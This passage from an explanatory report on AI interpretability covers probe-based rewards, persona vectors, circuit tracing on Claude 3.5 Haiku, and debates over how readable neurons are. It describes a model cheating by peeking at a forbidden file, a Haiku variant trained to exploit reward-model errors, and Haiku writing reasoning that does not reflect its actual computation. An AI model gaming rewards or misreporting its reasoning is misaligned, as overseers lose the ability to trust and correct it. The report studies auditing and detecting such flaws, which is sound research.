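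Other experiments have had mixed results. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a probe to penalise a model for peeking at a forbidden file in an arithmetic game. The penalty suppressed the cheating, but the original probe could become less reliable. A new probe, trained on the changed model's activations, scored between 0.97 and 0.98 at every stage. The activations therefore still contained information about the cheating, but a developer would have needed new labels to train a probe to detect it.

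In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a probe that recognised correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. When they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. In robotics, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports that choosing actions with much higher scores on SAE features did not make a robot more successful. A detector's accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to its value as a reward, because optimisation selects for outputs the detector overrates.

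Probes can also go out of date when nobody trains against them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a model with an ordinary reward for verifiably correct answers. A probe from before this training could still rank problems by whether their answers were derivable, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 in one set of runs. But its scores had shifted so far that the average for underivable problems was on the "derivable" side of the original threshold.

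Another drawback of training with internal detectors is that developers also want to use interpretability as an independent check on the finished model. Anthropic kept the two uses separate for Mythos Preview by never using feature scores as rewards. McGrath suggests using methods that need little compute in training and reserving different, more thorough ones for the audit, but he describes such solutions as hypothetical for now.

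### Detection without correction

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found much less encouraging results for hallucination probes in smaller models. In *Detection Without Correction*, they gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. They compared linear probes with output confidence, a score based on the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its own answer. Confidence detected errors better in five of the models, and the probes were slightly ahead in the two smallest. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe. The largest gap in the detailed results is 0.101, although the abstract gives 0.157. Unlike output confidence, probes can give a score before the answer begins.

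It is fair to question how Goodfire's reward probes would compare with output confidence, which takes almost no computation. Goodfire instead compared them with Gemma's written ratings of its own responses, and the probes were nearly 15 percentage points better at picking a successful response from 256 candidates.

Roy and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by steering. They computed a direction from the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers, and added it at six strengths to one layer just before the answer began. No wrong answer became right in any of the seven models, even when the models chose their words partly at random. Random choice should have produced a few right answers by luck, so the zeros may point to a fault in the steering or the scoring.

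Even if the zeros are right, they do not test Goodfire's method. Steering works only if pushing an activation along the probe's direction makes the model produce the missing fact. When the probe is used as a reward, it only has to rank good responses above bad ones, and training can then change any of the model's weights. Roy and colleagues also counted only correct answers as successes, whereas Goodfire's model could also succeed by retracting a claim when it didn't know the right fact, and most of its successes were retractions.

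### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors, from 2025, let developers use activations in training without rewarding the model for a probe's score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. It then automatically computes a direction v for it by subtracting average activations, as Roy and colleagues did for wrong answers.

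To screen training data, a developer measures how far each example would pull the model along this direction:

shift = (x_example − x_model) · v / ‖v‖

x_example is the activation for the training answer, and x_model is the activation for the model's own answer. If v is (0.6, 0.8), a training answer at (2, 3) scores 3.6 and the model's own answer at (1, 1) scores 1.4. The difference of 2.2 suggests that training on the example would strengthen the trait. According to the textbook, this method catches harmful examples that filters based on language models miss. OpenAI's toxic persona feature had similarly reacted to small amounts of bad data. The objection to probe rewards is weaker here because fixed examples cannot adapt to the detector.

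The vectors can also limit a trait during training. In preventative steering, the developer adds the unwanted trait's vector to the activations while the model trains and leaves it out afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the training data shifts the weights less toward producing it. McGrath cites preventative steering as one inspiration for Goodfire's work on training.

It is unclear whether any developer has used probe rewards or persona vectors to train a released model. Goodfire advertises the 58% reduction alongside Silico in *Understand and debug your AI model*, but the result comes from its own experiment with a research prototype based on Gemma. Later work on internal rewards is also research. For example, *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) trains cooperating agents with a reward based on attention signals, and also keeps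 the detector frozen.

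## Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing the computation behind an answer

A probe or an SAE feature can show that an activation contains certain information, but not how the model computed that information or how it uses it. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on a method for tracing those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of features joined by links that measure how strongly one feature affected another.

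### A replacement for the feed-forward steps

Each feed-forward step in a language model contains thousands of neurons, and many of them seem to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to do the same work with features that are easier to interpret. An SAE rewrites an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts a feed-forward step's output from its input, so it can take the place of that step. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

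a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ), and ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k W_dec,k→ℓ · a_k, with k running from 1 to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature scores, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the feed-forward step.

Features that write to several layers make the graphs shorter. When the researchers trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. But if the original model builds up the concept over several layers, the shorter graph doesn't show this.

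The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was 21.7%. The researchers also tested a transcoder as a replacement for the feed-forward steps of a small 18-layer research model. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

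The researchers correct the replacement model separately for each prompt to bring it closer to the original model. They add "error nodes", which contain whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because it is constructed to do so, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

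### Calculating and pruning the links

With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = a_s · w_s→t

One feature's contribution to another is its score, a_s, multiplied by the weight of the connection, w_s→t. Suppose a "Texas" feature is active when its inputs add up to more than 1. A "Dallas" feature with a score of 5 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 2.0, a "state" feature contributes 0.6, and an error node contributes −0.2. The total is 2.4, so the Texas feature is active. Without the Dallas feature, the total would be 0.4 and the Texas feature would be inactive.

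Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To find the important ones, the researchers ignore the signs and convert each node's incoming links into shares that add up to 1. They then add up the influence along paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The matrix A contains the shares for direct links, A² covers paths of two links, and so on. If the answer "Austin" gets 40% of its input directly from "Texas" and 60% from a "say Austin" feature, which gets half of its input from "Texas", the total influence of "Texas" is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

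Pruning removes the nodes and links with the least influence on the answer. It typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. Because hundreds of nodes may remain, researchers manually label them and group those that play similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that worked for all the cases they needed.

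### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have identified the state and then recalled its capital, or memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". The other was a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

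A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions by changing features in Haiku itself. On O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* podcast, Ameisen compared this approach to studying a mouse by switching off one part to see whether a behaviour stops.

| Change to Haiku's features | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and Haiku names other state capitals |
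| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Haiku gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Haiku answers "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most convincing, because the researchers found the California features using a separate prompt about Oakland, and the graph predicted which answer those features should produce. Similar swaps worked for places other than US states, though some required a stronger intervention.

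The effects on other features are weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They also typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

### Explaining faults

Some of the graphs explained behaviour that a developer would want to fix. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people or facts suppress them. In one hallucination, recognising a researcher's name seems to have suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model could not correctly name one of the researcher's papers. In another case, Haiku started from a target answer and invented an intermediate calculation that would lead to it, so its written reasoning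 did not reflect how it had reached the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined the version of Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit reward models' errors. Asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". Features for reward model errors contributed to the answer, but stronger routes in the graph bypassed them, so training had also produced a more direct habit of adding chocolate to recipes. Suppressing the reward model features nevertheless changed the answer to "vegetables". These features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, which would have been a useful clue for an auditor who did not know about the flaw.

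These were case studies of a model already in use, and the researchers chose them because the method had worked on them. By the standards used for the other cases in this report, attribution graphs were a research prototype.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Someone with training could often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. But each graph covers only one output token. At an hour per graph, analyzing a 200-token answer would take five weeks of full-time work, and many of the graphs would probably not be informative.

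Fixing the attention patterns leaves out an important part of the computation. In one example, a user asks when World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. The graph shows that Haiku answers "B" because a feature marks that option as correct, but it doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made the graph essentially useless.

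Error nodes can hide just as much. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This seriously limits the method's use in security work, because attackers often write unusual text, which the transcoder reconstructs poorly.

The graphs also show only active features by default. To explain a hallucination, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but has to suspect their involvement before adding them to the graph. Lindsey's team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up person, Michael Batkin.

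Feature labels can be wrong even for simple tasks. Haiku adds 36 and 59 using separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. The researchers at first labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They corrected such mistakes by checking the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. There is no comparable complete set of examples for refusals or deception.

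Finally, the replacement model may not respond to changes as the original does. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing features, which is good for a tool that suggests hypotheses. But the two models diverged substantially more as a change passed through more layers, so long chains of reasoning in the graphs are less trustworthy than short ones.

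Lindsey and colleagues concluded that if this method found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the method detects a quarter of dangerous models with no false alarms. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to 7.7%. If the method detected 95% of dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

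### Open tools and newer methods

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for popular open-weight models. Given a model with trained transcoders, the software library *circuit-tracer* calculates the graph, displays it, and lets the user change features to test it. Neuronpedia hosts a public version of the interface and published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other organisations. Outsiders no longer have to write their own software to produce a graph, but they still have to interpret it, and they can't trace Claude without access to its activations.

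Two later methods address the graphs' failure to explain attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains these patterns in terms of pairs of features and adds this information to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) identifies the signals that cause a model to attend to a particular token. Its method needs only one run of the original model and no replacement model.

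Tracing may also be possible without transcoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features, and they built an automatic tracing method on these neurons. This avoids the need to train a transcoder, which may work differently from the model. However, a sparse description is useful only if people can understand its parts. In Ameisen and colleagues' automated tests, neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when the researchers set all but the strong activations to zero, but transcoders still gave a substantially better balance between interpretability and accurate reconstruction.

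Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview included gradient estimates that resemble the links in an attribution graph, but it relied mainly on individual features, steering and activations translated into text.

### The claim that neurons were readable all along

On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that researchers had given up on individual neurons too soon. His best-known example is a neuron in an older image recognition model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The images it ignores make his explanation more convincing, because a description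 broad enough to fit any image would not predict them.

Cammarata argues that a neuron often starts by responding to one pattern and extends to related ones during training. A neuron that responded to the letter sequence "iy" might come to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence. The patterns can look unrelated to someone who doesn't know how the neuron developed.

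The essay says that in 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open-weight model, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports his preliminary estimates that nearly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron's positive and negative activity count as separate poles.

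The 1.7%, 70% and 90% figures measure different things, so they do not show that the share of readable neurons rose. The 2023 project had a language model write explanations and scored them by how well they predicted each neuron's activity. The new estimate counts neurons with one main meaning, which is a looser standard. A neuron might respond mainly to legal language but also to so many other things that "legal language" predicts its activity poorly. Cammarata also had much better AI tools this time. The Qwen estimate is also for a different model and counts poles instead of whole neurons.

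The uncertainty comes mostly from deciding what counts as one meaning, not from the small sample. If Cammarata's judgements are right, a random sample of 500 would put the true share for GPT-2 XL at roughly 66% to 74%. A fairer comparison would apply the 2023 test to the new explanations, or the new standard to the old ones.

An anonymous OpenAI employee thought the essay might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. Nanda thought Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still seemed to mix concepts.

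Nanda also objects that, even if every label were right, understanding part of what a neuron does wouldn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons work in combination. In his example, reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, so nobody could check them all by hand, and a harmful computation might involve many more than two neurons. Cammarata is more hopeful, because each neuron that researchers understand limits the possible explanations for the neurons connected to it.

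Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3, but the technical paper had not been published when the essay came out. His employer sells interpretability tools, which is another reason to wait for independent tests. If those tests confirm the results, they would strengthen the case for tracing neurons directly, as Arora and colleagues do.

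### Reliable detection or practical usefulness

Researchers also disagree about how much understanding they need. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. That standard is demanding, because an audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if the method would have found most problems. It is also hard to know whether Anthropic has met it, since nobody knows how many problems a real model has. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by testing audits on models with planted flaws. In 2026, Anthropic's automated auditor, working without the training data, missed the motivation planted in Haiku in most attempts.

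By contrast, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability after its negative results with SAEs. This approach judges methods by how useful they are on practical tasks. A team working this way can deploy a probe without understanding the whole network, and it can drop a complicated method if a simpler one works as well. The Gemini probes are a good example of what this approach can achieve.

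The forum post *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that this only postpones the need for understanding. A developer can train a probe for deception on a few examples, but then has to show that it detects deception. To label the test cases, the developer may need to know whether the model was deceiving or only produced text that looked deceptive. Testing on models trained to deceive doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may write differently from ordinary models. The developer would also need scores from a range of harmless models to know when a score is unusually high.

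The post accepts that probes are reasonable for detecting jailbreaks, where people can judge the result from the text, and that extensive behavioural tests may be good enough for detecting deception too. Its objection therefore applies mainly to problems not visible in the model's output, which developers would also have to find to meet Amodei's goal.

Lindsey and colleagues see a role for both probes and tracing. A simple probe may be enough to test a hypothesis about how a model works. They expect that coming up with the hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, especially as models become more capable, and that tracing will help most with that step. They say they found mechanisms in their graphs that they would not have guessed, but acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and that they did not write down their predictions beforehand.
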